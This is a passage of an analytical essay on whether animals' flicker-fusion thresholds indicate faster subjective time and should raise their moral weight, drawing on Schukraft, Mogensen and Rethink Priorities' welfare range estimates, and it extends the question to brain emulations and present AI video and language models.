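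In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen would make the correction even smaller. He suggests a 10 to 30% chance that species differ in ways that matter morally, compared with Schukraft's 70%, mainly because he doubts that feeling longer makes pain worse in itself. If we keep Schukraft's 55% for the last step, the flycatcher's multiplier falls to between 1.08 and 1.24 and the chicken's to between 1.02 and 1.07.

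### What the multiplier assumes

The calculation assumes that the rate of experience is proportional to the threshold. If the rate rose with the square root of the threshold, the flycatcher's ratio would be 1.56 rather than 2.43, before adjusting for uncertainty.

Proportionality also requires the two scales to share a zero point. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as one at 10 °C, because 0 °C is not the absence of heat. Similarly, part of the rate of experience might not depend on the flicker threshold. If half of a person's rate were independent of the threshold and the other half rose in proportion to it, the flycatcher's ratio would be 1.72. Strict proportionality also implies that an animal that cannot see flicker at any speed experiences no time, which is absurd for a blind animal that is plainly awake and in pain.

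The measurements also have to be comparable. The chicken study that Schukraft cites reported a threshold of 87 ± 9 Hz, which gives ratios from 1.3 to 1.6. The choice of human threshold affects the ratio more. Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues found a threshold of almost 90 Hz in people's peripheral vision. With that figure, the chicken's ratio is 0.97, so it no longer gets extra weight.

The 61% of cases in which the two hours count equally combine a 29% chance, by Schukraft's figures, that species do not differ in how fast they experience time and a 32% chance that they differ but CFF does not show how. In the second case, the chicken's experience could be faster or slower than a person's. Using a multiplier of exactly 1 assumes that these possibilities balance out.

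The result also depends on which animal's hour is the unit. In the table, which uses human hours, a flycatcher's hour is worth 1.56. If we use flycatcher hours, a human hour has a 39% chance of being worth 0.41 (60 Hz divided by 146 Hz) and a 61% chance of being worth 1. The average is 0.77, which makes a flycatcher's hour worth 1.30 human hours. Both calculations use the same beliefs, but averaging a ratio and averaging its inverse give different answers. A charity would need a reason to prefer one unit before relying on either result.

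### Flicker in the welfare range estimates

Rethink Priorities later used flicker thresholds in a larger project, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022. The project's results, published in *Welfare Range Estimates*, compare eleven farmed species with people by their welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given time.

The researchers reviewed evidence on about a hundred traits that might be related to how intense an animal's feelings can be, such as parental care and the ability to stop a learned response that no longer brings a reward. Laura Duffy then ran 10,000 simulations for each species, because researchers are often unsure whether an animal has a given trait. For example, if the researchers judged that pigs probably had a trait, a simulated pig had between a 75% and 100% chance of having it.

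In the simplest models, the program added up the traits and divided the total by the human total. Duffy then adjusted the result for flicker and multiplied it by the probability that the species is sentient. The median estimates were 0.332 of the human range for chickens, 0.056 for salmon and 0.031 for shrimp.

For the flicker adjustment, Duffy assumed a 28% chance that an animal's CFF matters for its welfare range and used the ratio of its CFF to a person's. If the adjustment is a simple weighted average, it multiplies the chicken's estimate by about 1.13:

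0.28 × 1.45 + 0.72 × 1 ≈ 1.13

This is a small change for an estimate whose 90% range runs from 0.002 to 0.869. On the same assumption, even an extremely low threshold could reduce an animal's estimate by no more than 28%. But a high threshold can lift an animal's range above a person's, which adding up traits alone cannot do because the method assumes that people have every trait on the list.

Duffy does not derive the 28%, but it equals 70% multiplied by 40%, the two figures from Schukraft that Rethink Priorities gives as the basis for the adjustment. Schukraft's 40% already includes the 70% chance that species differ. If the researchers multiplied the two, they discounted for the same doubt twice, and the figure should have been about 39%. Correcting this would raise the multiplier for chickens only from 1.13 to 1.18.

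A more serious problem is that Duffy describes making the adjustment for all eleven species. All but pigs and chickens are fish or invertebrates, which Schukraft's definition of ideal conditions excludes. A low threshold in a crab or shrimp may just reflect the dim water it lives in, so the adjustment could lower its estimated welfare range for a reason unrelated to its experience.

The project's simulation also has no setting for flicker. Before running it, users decide how to treat unknown or unlikely traits and how much extra weight to give the best-supported ones. Someone who rejects the flicker adjustment would have to remove it from the code, which is public.

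The project's researchers called all their estimates placeholders. In a later reply to criticism, Fischer agreed that the precise numbers are almost certainly wrong. More research on neglected animals would probably raise the estimates for fish and flies, while treating traits as matters of degree would lower some others.

It is less clear whether the 2024 book kept the adjustment. Fischer devotes one chapter to neuron counts and another to the intensity of experience, but no chapter or section title mentions flicker or experienced time. That suggests flicker was not a central topic, though the estimates in the eighth chapter could still include an adjustment for it. Anyone who wants to apply a multiplier for experienced time to those estimates would first need to check whether they already include one.

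### Counting duration twice

Rethink Priorities describes welfare ranges as comparisons of intensity at a single moment, not over time. The speed of experience fits poorly into such a measure because it makes a difference only as time passes. If an animal's worst pain were half as intense as a person's but its experience ran twice as fast, a full adjustment for speed would make its welfare range equal to a person's, even though it could never feel pain as intense as a person can.

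Multiplying the adjusted figure by clock time can still give a sensible total. In an example of such a calculation from Rethink Priorities, a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a person's, and both ranges extend equally far above and below neutral. Hens in cages are halfway from neutral to the worst state they can be in, and hens in cage-free barns are a quarter of the way there. Moving a hen from a cage to a cage-free barn for a year then improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. This is worth 2.5% of a year of healthy human life, or 0.025 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

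If the 10% already includes an adjustment for experienced time, an analyst who also converts the hen's year into 1.45 years of experienced time would be adjusting for it twice. If both adjustments used the full ratio, the hen would get a multiplier of 1.45 × 1.45, or about 2.1. With the discounted multipliers of 1.13 and 1.18, the total would be about 1.3. For a flycatcher, using the full ratio twice would raise the multiplier from 2.4 to almost 6.

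Comparisons of whole lives can also count the rate of experience twice. Rethink Priorities defines an animal's capacity for welfare as its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. An animal that has half a person's welfare range and lives for 10 years has one-sixteenth of the capacity of a person who lives for 80. If lifespan is measured in years of experienced time instead of calendar years, it already includes the rate of experience, so the welfare range must leave that rate out.

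A reader raised a related worry in an online discussion of Schukraft's earlier report. If we give an animal more moral weight because it experiences more time, and then add up its welfare over that time, we count the extra time twice. Schukraft agreed that the rate of experience should not affect moral status, since having more welfare does not make that welfare worth more, but thought the rate could still affect how much welfare an animal can have over its life. Schukraft suggested that anyone who found this confusing apply the rate only to the welfare that animals actually experience.

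It is safer to use the welfare range only for the intensity of pain, measure the pain's duration in clock time, and include the rate of experience as a separate multiplier. Anyone who doubts that flicker thresholds are evidence about experienced time can then set that multiplier to 1 without changing the rest of the calculation.

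## Whether more experienced time would mean more welfare

If a flycatcher experiences more time per second than a person, ten seconds of pain would feel longer to the bird. Premise 5 assumes that pain is worse when it feels longer, and the bird would be worse off only if that is true.

### Measuring pain by how it feels

The main argument for the premise compares duration with intensity. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft (2020) imagines two subjects who receive the same electric shock. If it hurts one of them more, that one is worse off, because what matters is how intense the pain feels. Schukraft argues that we should likewise measure the pain's length by how long it feels.

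The premise also fits how people would choose. Lee describes a choice between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. In one, your brain will run at twice its normal speed, so the hour will be like two ordinary hours. Lee agrees that common sense favours the session at normal speed. But he ultimately denies that experiences have the kind of felt length that would justify the choice.

Felt duration might also explain why some philosophers think that an hour of intense suffering is worse than an hour of equally intense happiness is good. Time tends to seem slower when people are in pain than when they are happy, so the hour of suffering may feel longer.

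Schukraft points out that the premise does not require welfare to consist only of pleasure and pain. Theories on which welfare also depends on getting what you want, or on goods such as friendship and knowledge, still give some weight to how experiences feel, but the premise covers only that part of welfare. In an online discussion of Mogensen's paper, Michael St. Jules imagined two people with the same goals, such as marrying and having children, who live nearly identical lives over the same years. If one of them experiences time twice as fast, that person's goals do not matter twice as much.

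### The hot stove

Mogensen answers the argument from intensity in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. When you touch a hot stove, the intensity of your pain differs from the heat of the stove. Similarly, how long the pain lasts differs from how long your hand is on the stove. Schukraft is right that we should care about the pain and not the stove, but this only means that we should measure how long the pain lasts, which we can do with a clock.

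The comparison would support the importance of felt duration only if we cared about how intense a pain seems rather than how intense it is. Mogensen is not sure that this distinction makes sense.

Schukraft could reply that a measure of how bad a pain is for the sufferer should include felt duration rather than clock duration, because clock duration, unlike intensity, is not part of how the pain feels. But this reply would require explaining what felt duration is and why more of it is worse. Mogensen's main argument is that the best theories of felt duration do not provide that explanation.

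### Racing thoughts

On one of these theories, an event feels longer when more conscious thought takes place during it. Suppose two people have equally intense toothaches for ten minutes, and one person's thoughts are racing. Mogensen finds it intuitively clear that the racing thoughts do not in themselves make the toothache worse. They could make it worse indirectly, because attention, expectation and a tendency to imagine the worst all affect how much pain people feel. But those effects change the intensity of the pain, and premise 5 compares pains of the same intensity. Mogensen thinks much the same holds for Prosser's theory, which ties felt duration to chances to act.

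One could object that if we care about felt duration, and it turns out to be the pace of thought, then we care about the pace of thought. Pain may also seem unimportant when described in terms of nerve cells, but we don't conclude that it is.

Mogensen replies that philosophers disagree about whether pain is nothing more than activity in nerve cells, and that we know from our own experience why pain matters. We understand felt duration less clearly, which is why we needed a theory of it. A theory that describes felt duration in terms of thoughts uses something we also know from our own experience. If felt duration seems unimportant when described this way, it may have seemed important before only because our idea of it was vague.

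This is convincing for ordinary racing thoughts, but Kalish, in the bioethics thesis *The Subject in Subjective Time*, suspects that the example misleads us. People picture a few thoughts speeding up while the rest of the mind keeps its normal pace. If every mental process sped up, including perception, the person would no longer notice their thoughts racing, and the world would seem to move in slow motion. We may have no reliable intuition about how bad a pain would be in that state. This matters for birds because the argument from flicker assumes that the bird's whole mind is fast. But it only removes a reason to reject premise 5, and does not explain why a pain would be worse in a faster mind.

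### Counting frames of pain

The frame theory seems to explain how experienced time could affect welfare. If experience comes in frames, each frame of pain could be one unit of pain, and a bird with 24 frames per second would suffer 2.4 times as much as a person with 10 in the same amount of time.

Mogensen objects that a mind could be conscious without having frames. Even if human experience comes in frames, consciousness doesn't seem to require them, and a mind with continuous experience could surely be in pain. We couldn't measure how much pain it had in a minute by counting frames.

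If a mind's experience has no definite number of units, we cannot compare its pain with ours at all. If it has infinitely many, its briefest twinge contains more units than a human lifetime of agony. We could also treat each unbroken stretch of consciousness as a single unit, but then eight hours of pain would be no worse for this mind than one second, as long as it was unconscious before and after.

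None of these answers is acceptable, so the number of frames cannot be what fundamentally makes a longer pain worse. A higher frame rate could still make pain worse for some other reason, and Mogensen considers two.

### Peaks that a slower mind averages out

Most pains fluctuate, and a mind with long frames might blend a sharp moment with a mild one. That would make the pain less bad overall if, as some philosophers believe, a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad.

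To illustrate, let badness be the square of intensity, and take a pain that spends half of each second at intensity 2 and the other half at intensity 8. A mind that averages the two feels a steady 5, so the badness is:

5² = 25

A mind with shorter frames feels both levels separately, and the average badness is:

(2² + 8²) ÷ 2 = 34

The same second of pain is therefore 36% worse for the faster mind. If the pain stays constant at intensity 5, however, the badness is 25 for both minds. Extra speed also makes no further difference once the frames are short enough to separate the peaks, so this example gives no reason to think that a mind with twice the frame rate suffers twice as much.

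Mogensen calls it pure conjecture that a slower mind would feel the average. If it registered only the highest intensity in each frame, it would feel a steady 8, the badness would be 64, and the slower mind would suffer more. We could not use flicker thresholds to determine whether it feels the average or the highest intensity, because they measure how finely an animal resolves light, not pain.

Even if the conjecture is correct, the faster mind suffers more because the moments it feels are more intense, not because its pain feels longer. Premise 5 is about pains of equal intensity, so this effect does not support it.

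### Gaps between moments of pain

The other possibility is that people's waking experience comes in short bursts, with unnoticed gaps of unconsciousness between them. A mind with a higher frame rate could then fit more bursts of pain into each second and leave less time for the gaps.

Suppose each burst lasts 40 ms and is followed by a gap of 60 ms. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. A person would have ten bursts per second and be in pain for 400 ms of each second. The table shows what happens if the bursts come faster.

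| Bursts per second | Pain per second of clock time | Compared with ten bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 ms | 1 |
| 20 | 800 ms | 2 |
| 24 | 960 ms | 2.4 |
| 25 | 1,000 ms | 2.5 |
| 50 (shortened to 20 ms each) | 1,000 ms | 2.5 |

At 25 bursts per second the gaps have gone and pain fills the whole second, so going faster cannot add any more. In general, if bursts last x ms and gaps last y ms, the most that extra speed can do is multiply the pain by:

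1 + y/x

With these figures the limit is 2.5, just above the flycatcher's ratio of 2.4. If the bursts lasted 90 ms and the gaps 10 ms, the limit would be only about 1.1.

This explanation depends partly on a guess that there are gaps in experience. Herzog and colleagues write as if there are, but Mogensen argues that their experiments show only that the content of experience changes in jumps. A liquid crystal screen also changes in jumps, but it holds each picture until the next one arrives, without going dark in between. Still, if there were gaps, people might not notice them. Each burst of experience could present the state of the body over the moments just before it, so that pain would seem unbroken.

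The other guess is that bursts stay the same length when they come more often. If 20 bursts lasted 20 ms each, they would add up to 400 ms of pain, as before. Mogensen knows of no reason to expect a constant length even within one person, and the assumption is even more doubtful across species.

If both guesses are right, a faster mind suffers more, but only because it spends more clock time in pain. For example, a person who seemed to be in pain for ten seconds might have been in pain for four and unconscious for the other six. A clock that stopped during the gaps would measure how long the pain lasted, and felt duration would make no further difference to how much the person suffered. Mogensen therefore concludes that the explanation supports measuring suffering by clock time.

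A charity might not care about the distinction, since a bird with more bursts of experience per second would have more pain per hour on either view. But the right multiplier would then depend on how much unconscious time the extra bursts replace, and it would equal the ratio of frame rates only until there was no unconscious time left to replace.

### Moments without duration

The main replies to Mogensen responded to drafts and appeared online before *Noûs* published the paper in November 2025. One of the best came from St. Jules, in the discussion of the forum summary. The limit of 1 + y/x depends on each burst taking up some time. If bursts were instantaneous, any number of them could fit into a second. We would have to count them instead of adding up their lengths, and twice as many bursts would mean twice as much pain.

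Measuring pain by clock time gives an absurd result for a mind whose experience comes in bursts with no duration. The durations add up to zero, so the mind would count as having no pain even if it were in constant agony. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that needed more thought, and compared it to the puzzle of events that have zero probability but can still happen.

St. Jules's reply succeeds against the claim that clock time is the right measure for every possible mind. Mogensen rejected frame counting because it fails for continuous minds, whether or not any exist, and by the same standard instantaneous minds are a problem for clock time. But the reply gives little support to the argument about birds. St. Jules notes that even a neuron takes time to fire, and there is no evidence that a bird's experience, or a person's, consists of instants.

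Another commenter, Vasco, suggested that time comes in tiny indivisible steps and that a mind has one state of experience per step. Mogensen answered that a frame of experience could last for many such steps. Even if Vasco is right, every mind would go through the same number of steps in a second, so counting them would measure clock time rather than felt duration.

### How much happens to the subject

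Kalish tries to explain directly why a pain would be worse in a faster mind, starting from two views of welfare. On the "container" view, what matters is the amount of welfare in the world, and people and animals hold it as buckets hold water. On the "subject" view, welfare matters because it happens to someone. We should then ask how much welfare happens to the subject, and a faster mind might have more "subject" in each second for it to happen to.

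The usual way to total an experience is to add up its value at each moment of clock time:

total = ∫ E(t) dt

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at time t. Kalish multiplies this by the speed at which the subject is running, T′(t):

total = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

For ten seconds of pain at a constant intensity of 5, the usual calculation gives a total of 50 for any mind. Kalish's formula also gives 50 for a mind running at normal human speed, but it gives 120 for one running 2.4 times as fast.

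The formula needs a measure of the subject's speed. Kalish rejects frame rate because if frames came faster while the rest of the mind kept its normal pace, the subject would only experience the same events in more detail. (If faster frames alone sped up experience, a person could experience a conversation before it took place.) Kalish instead uses the speed of the thinking by which the subject takes in the world.

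When Kalish put the proposal to him, Mogensen asked why we should identify the subject with its thoughts rather than its feelings. A creature with feelings but no thoughts could matter morally, while one with thoughts but no feelings seems hollow. If the subject is its feelings, the speed of its thoughts seems irrelevant.

Kalish accepts much of this and argues that feelings may have a speed too. A brain running twice as fast fires twice as many neurons and processes twice as much of any hormone per second. Checking at regular intervals how much of the hormone is in use and adding up the results would be a bad way to measure it, because a slower brain would seem to process more. We measure pain this way when we add up its intensity over clock time.

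The comparison depends on whether pain is something the brain produces at a rate, like water flowing through a pipe, or a level, like the temperature of a room. A faster brain might produce more pain per second in the first case, but need not in the second, where pain has an intensity and lasts for some amount of clock time. Kalish admits that a level of happiness seems different from an amount of consciousness, and that the process behind the feeling of slowed time may not be the one that sets the rate of consciousness. The proposal gives defenders of premise 5 a coherent formula, but no independent reason to believe that a faster mind contains more pain.

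### Intuitions about fast minds

St. Jules also imagined two identical brains that go through the same events, one of them in half the time. He thinks any plausible theory should imply that both brains experience the same amount of pleasure and pain. If so, the faster brain experiences twice as much per second of clock time, as premise 5 implies.

Mogensen replied that we cannot reach this conclusion just by describing the mind without reference to time, because real experience unfolds in time and such a description must be incomplete. This answers one argument for the conclusion, but Mogensen says he did not mean to show that it is false. St. Jules can agree that experience unfolds in time and still deny that its pace by the clock affects how good or bad it is. He can therefore keep his intuition, though it concerns two copies of the same brain and is little help in comparing a flycatcher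 with a person.

Clock time also has difficult cases. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes Shiller's question of what would happen if someone paused a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience. A defender of clock time can say that the experience stops during the pause. That is harder to say about a mind that runs very slowly, in which a brief twinge would count as centuries of pain if measured by clock time.

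Mogensen does not claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure. He gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor experienced time matters in itself, and that something else makes longer pains worse.

Intuitions about extreme cases may still count in favour of felt duration. Kalish would not swap one second of agony for half a second of agony that felt like a million years. *Draft amnesty week response to Mogenson on subjective time*, an earlier outline of the thesis, appeals to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Under this method, a firm judgement can support a principle that matches it even if nobody can explain why the principle is true. This is a fair reason not to dismiss premise 5 altogether.

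But a million years of agony would also bring enormous dread and despair, which Mogensen accepts can make pain worse. A cleaner test would compare two animals in the same constant pain, neither having any thoughts about it, but one with a faster mind. It is much less obvious that the animal with the faster mind would suffer more.

The choice between the two measures affects slow animals as well as fast ones. The leatherback turtle's threshold is a quarter of the usual human one. If felt duration mattered and were proportional to CFF, an hour of pain in the turtle would count for only 15 minutes, instead of the full hour it counts for by clock time.

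## Whether the inference extends to fast artificial minds

For an artificial mind on fast hardware, measuring a pain by felt duration instead of clock time could change how much the pain counts by a factor of a thousand or a million.

### The argument from speed

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain the idea with an upload, an emulation of a particular brain. Someone would scan the brain finely enough to map its neurons and their connections, add a theory of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result as a program. Suppose the upload is conscious, runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, and watches the world through a camera. If someone drops a coffee mug, the upload can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while the mug falls. One second of clock time is about 17 minutes for the upload.

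Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish a change in the rate of subjective time from a distorted sense of time. Cocaine may make a person's thoughts race, but it probably does little to speed up the brain's basic computations. More likely, the person jumps between thoughts more often and spends less time on each. Phillips and Arstila would count those racing thoughts as a reason for time to feel slower, but for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the rate of subjective time changes only if the underlying process changes speed.

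If a judge sentenced the upload to four calendar years in prison, it would experience 4,000 years before its release. If the judge meant four years of the upload's time, the sentence would end after about a day and a half. A similar problem arises when a fast AI and a person are both in pain and a doctor must choose which to help first. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that subjective duration counts wherever the length of an experience matters in itself, but they say they "formulate (but do not argue for)" this principle.

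In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of emulated people, or "ems". A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed, and thinks that kilo-ems would be typical. In the chapter *Scales*, he compares nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with circuit boards, where signals travel at about half the speed of light, or between about one million and 300 million times faster.

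In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people. They treat subjective time as the right measure of what a mind gains from a longer life. A fast mind could then be a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being than a person from the same resources.

Bostrom and Shulman state the underlying premise most directly in a later list of tentative claims, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). It proposes that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, and that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience.

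This argument does not depend on flicker data, but it holds only if the process stays otherwise the same when it speeds up. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011), an online discussion with later updates, treats the average firing rate of neurons as a rough animal counterpart to processor speed. One theoretical model, based on how much glucose brains use, gives 6.18 firings per second for a mouse, 5.03 for a rat and 1.68 for a person. By that measure a rat's brain is about three times as fast as ours, although the rat's flicker threshold is only about two-thirds of the usual human one. But rat and human brains differ in more than speed, so neither ratio need match the ratio of experienced time. Tomasik also questioned whether average firing rate is a good proxy for the rate of experience.

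### A brain emulation at a thousand times normal speed

Consider a person with a flicker threshold of 60 Hz. Engineers emulate the person's brain and eyes in a simulated room with a simulated lamp, then run everything a thousand times faster. A lamp that flickers 60 times in a simulated second now flickers 60,000 times in a second of clock time. The emulation's threshold by clock time is therefore:

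60 Hz × 1,000 = 60,000 Hz

This threshold is more than 400 times the flycatcher's highest result, but it adds no evidence about experienced time. Anyone who knows the original threshold and the speed setting can calculate it without running a flicker test. If the emulation has a thousand times as much experience per second, that is because its whole mind runs faster, which also raises the threshold.

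A flicker test could still be useful to someone who did not know the copy's speed setting. If the original person's threshold was 60 Hz and the copy's is 60,000 Hz, the copy is probably running a thousand times faster. The test indicates speed in this case because the two minds are otherwise the same. We also know the flycatcher's threshold, but we do not know whether the rest of its mind differs from ours in the same proportion.

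Engineers could also slow an emulation's simulated retina without slowing its thinking. If they ran only the retina at a tenth of its new speed, the threshold would fall sharply, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the emulation's pain now felt shorter.

The threshold would also change if the emulation watched a real lamp through a camera. Each second of its own time would last a millisecond by the clock, so a thousandth as much light would reach the camera during that second. The lamp would look a thousand times dimmer unless the engineers amplified the signal. People's thresholds fall in dim light, so the emulation's would probably be well below 60,000 Hz even though its mind was running at full speed.

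One of the main difficulties in comparing a bird with a person is that their thoughts have no common unit. This isn't a problem when comparing a person with an emulation of them that runs a thousand times faster. The emulation goes through the same thoughts, so it has a thousand times as many per second, whatever the unit. If human experience comes in frames, the emulation also has a thousand times as many frames per second.

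A fast emulation that controls a physical body would not gain chances to act in proportion to its speed. A robot arm the size of a human arm could not move a thousand times faster than a human arm, so an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would have plenty of time to plan each movement but would make few extra ones. Hanson therefore expects fast emulations to use smaller bodies, about a millimetre tall at that speed.

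### A high-speed camera

A camera that records 10,000 frames per second can capture flicker at up to 5,000 Hz, which is 34 times the flycatcher's highest threshold. Each flicker cycle takes two frames, one for the bright phase and one for the dark phase. Nobody concludes from this that the camera experiences time, let alone 34 times as much of it as the bird.

A defender of the argument from flicker can reply that thresholds are meant to compare minds we already believe are conscious, and that a camera has no rate of experience because it has no experience. This is fair, but it means that fine temporal resolution is evidence about experience only when combined with something else. The camera also raises the same problem when we connect it to a conscious mind.

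Suppose a biologist films a killer fly's hunt, which takes about a quarter of a second. At 10,000 frames per second, the film has 2,500 frames and lasts 100 seconds when played back at 25 frames per second. The biologist can study changes too fast for a flycatcher, or any other bird, to see. Together, the biologist and the camera have far better temporal resolution than the bird, but the biologist's mind still runs at its normal speed.

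Similarly, an animal's eye could supply fast detail to a slower mind. This is possible even if the animal can be trained to choose a flickering light, because the biologist could also learn to pick out a lamp flickering at 5,000 Hz by checking the film.

### Present AI models

Current AI models do much more with their input than a camera does, but unlike the emulation, they are not copies of a brain whose normal speed we know.

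A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs the prompt through its network to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. If a user waits a week before replying, the model does no computation for that conversation in the meantime.

Video models turn pictures into tokens too. According to Google's developer documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second of video by default. Each frame becomes 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at higher resolution, and the sound adds 32 tokens per second. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate.

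One frame per second is enough to follow flicker at up to 0.5 Hz, slightly worse than the giant African snail's 0.6 Hz. The snail sees faster flicker as a steady light, but frames with brief exposures would each show the lamp either on or off. A lamp that flashes exactly once a second could appear lit in every frame or dark in every frame, and a slightly faster one could seem to flicker very slowly.

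Some people see a spinning wheel appear to turn backwards in steady light, as wheels often do in films. Mogensen cites this as evidence that human vision also samples the scene at intervals. Researchers dispute whether human experience comes in frames, but a video model does receive its input as frames.

Those frames are a poor guide to any rate of experience, because a developer can choose how many the model receives, such as one every two seconds instead of one every second. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) explains that some Gemini models can now also choose which parts of a video to inspect and at what frame rate. They can go back to a brief moment and sample it more finely. If frames of input were moments of experience, a developer could double a model's experienced time by changing one number in a request.

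The frame rate is also per second of video, not per second of clock time. In the default mode, the software puts all the frames into the model's input together. An hour of video supplies 3,600 frames and, at low resolution, about 360,000 tokens including sound. These numbers are the same whether the computer takes ten seconds or ten minutes to process the video. A flycatcher, by contrast, has to watch a lamp for a second to see a second of flicker.

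A model can receive every frame it needs and still miss what changes between them. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan et al., 2025) tested this with videos in which each frame looked like random noise and a shape or word became visible only through changes over time. People recognised the content of more than 98% of the videos, while the leading video-language models of the time recognised none. The frame rate of a model's input therefore doesn't measure its temporal resolution the way a trained animal's flicker threshold measures the animal's.

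#### Three speeds for one machine

We could ignore the input and measure how fast a model writes or how fast its chips run. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second on chips that run at a billion cycles per second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, and people speak at about 150 words per minute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say the fastest observed neurons fire 1,000 times per second.

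| Measure | Model | Person | Model compared with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest flicker it can follow | 0.5 Hz | 60 Hz | 1/120 |
| Words produced per second | 75 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Fastest hardware events per second | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |

Depending on the measure, the same machine is 120 times slower than a person, 30 times faster or a million times faster. The millionfold figure does not mean that the model thinks a million times faster, because at 100 tokens per second each chip ticks ten million times for every token the model writes. With an emulation, we could work out how many ticks it takes to reproduce one second of the original brain's activity. We have no such conversion for a language model, because it has no original brain.

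Different measures of speed also give different results in people. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses collect at least a billion. They regard this gap, a factor of 100 million, as unexplained. We can still say that a person has one second of experience per second, because human experience is the standard for the comparison. To place an AI model on that scale, we would have to know which of its processes, if any, produce experience. Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree.

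### Evidence that animals provide and AI models do not

The argument about birds relies on shared ancestry as well as flicker thresholds. Birds and people inherited their eyes and brains from a common ancestor, so if fast vision went with fast experience in people, that would be some reason to expect the same in birds. An emulation is more closely connected to us because it copies a human brain. Present AI models neither share this ancestry nor copy a brain. They can describe time slowing down in an accident, but they learned from text by people who described it, so their descriptions are weak evidence that they have felt anything similar.

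Fast eyes also use a lot of energy, so evolution would be unlikely to keep them unless the animal could use what they detect. Extra video frames cost money too, because customers pay for the tokens. Doshi and Lučić report that letting the model choose what to inspect can cut token use by up to 88% and costs by up to 66%. But engineers weigh those costs against how well the model answers a customer's question, so a high frame rate may show only that someone asked about something fast, such as a moving ball.

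An animal also has to act in time on what it sees, whereas a model that summarises a recorded lecture has no such deadline. A robot that catches balls is more like an animal in this respect, but its engineers could give it a fast camera and a fast control program without giving it any experience.

The evolutionary argument for linking fast vision with fast experience does not apply to AI models. A separate argument, based on running the same process faster, might still apply to emulations, depending partly on how we should compare two runs of the same mind.

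### One life at different speeds

Mogensen tests the argument with an imaginary woman called Simone. From birth, tiny probes record everything that happens in her nervous system, down to the molecules. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her entire neural life on a computer. Mogensen assumes for the example that each simulation creates a new person with exactly Simone's experiences. One simulation takes less than an hour, and another takes decades.

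Many people think these lives feel equally good or bad overall, whatever speed they run at. If they are right, clock time cannot be the measure of how much a headache's length matters, because the same headache lasts much longer by the clock in the slow run than in the fast one. Felt duration would explain why the lives are equal. Mogensen grants that this explanation is plausible if the lives are equal, but rejects two arguments that they are.

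#### Nobody could tell the difference

One argument is that two lives must feel equally good or bad overall if those living them cannot tell them apart, and the copies cannot tell from the inside which run they are in.

Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences to be indistinguishable when they last for some time. Comparing them only at the end would not be enough. Someone who has been in pain for one minute, but falsely remembers five earlier minutes of pain, might be unable to tell this from six minutes of pain, even though the six minutes are worse. We therefore have to compare the experiences moment by moment, which requires a way of matching the moments.

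If we match moments in the two copies' lives by clocks that start at birth, the lives are easy to tell apart, because after half an hour the copy in the fast run may be middle-aged while the copy in the slow run is a newborn. If we match the moments by subjective time, the lives are indistinguishable, but that assumes subjective time is the right basis for comparison, which is the conclusion the argument was meant to support.

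A defender could say instead that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way at all to match their moments so that each pair feels the same. Mogensen replies with another forgetful mind, which feels constant pain for one second in one case and for two in the other. We can match each time t in the shorter pain with this time in the longer one:

f(t) = 2t

Each moment of a one-second pain can be paired with the moment twice as far into a two-second pain, so the moment at 0.3 seconds goes with the moment at 0.6 seconds. The paired moments feel exactly alike, so the two pains count as indistinguishable. But two seconds of pain are surely worse than one, so two experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense and still differ in how bad they are.

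#### The computation is the same

The other argument is that every run carries out the same computation. Computer scientists often describe computation with a Turing machine, an abstract machine that moves through a series of states according to fixed rules. The rules determine the order of the states, but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this kind, its speed should make no difference. In the discussion that Tomasik started, Pablo Stafforini argued that a faster run contains the same amount of pain in less time. Tomasik agreed that if happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly a computer runs them.

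Mogensen replies, much as in St. Jules's case of the two identical brains, that a description without time is incomplete. Critics of the idea that thinking is computation have long made this objection to Turing machines. Defenders usually respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation, not by saying that time is irrelevant.

### A defence of the equal lives

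The example of the one-second and two-second pains challenges the claim that the lives are equal more directly than the point about Turing machines does, but someone who thinks the computation is what matters can answer it.

If both pains occur in digital minds running at the same speed, the two-second pain takes twice as many steps as the one-second pain. But Simone's copies go through the same number of steps at different speeds. Someone who counts steps can therefore agree that the longer pain is worse and still think the copies' lives are equal.

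Counting steps makes the amount of experience depend on how often the programmer chooses to update the simulation. One programmer might update a simulated brain every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and another every hundredth. The second simulation needs ten times as many steps for the same life, but it would be strange if it therefore contained ten times as much pain. A better unit is the amount of the original brain's activity that the simulation reproduces. A second of Simone's headache then counts as one second in every run, however many steps the computer takes. This unit applies only to simulations of an original brain, so it doesn't help with a language model or a flycatcher.

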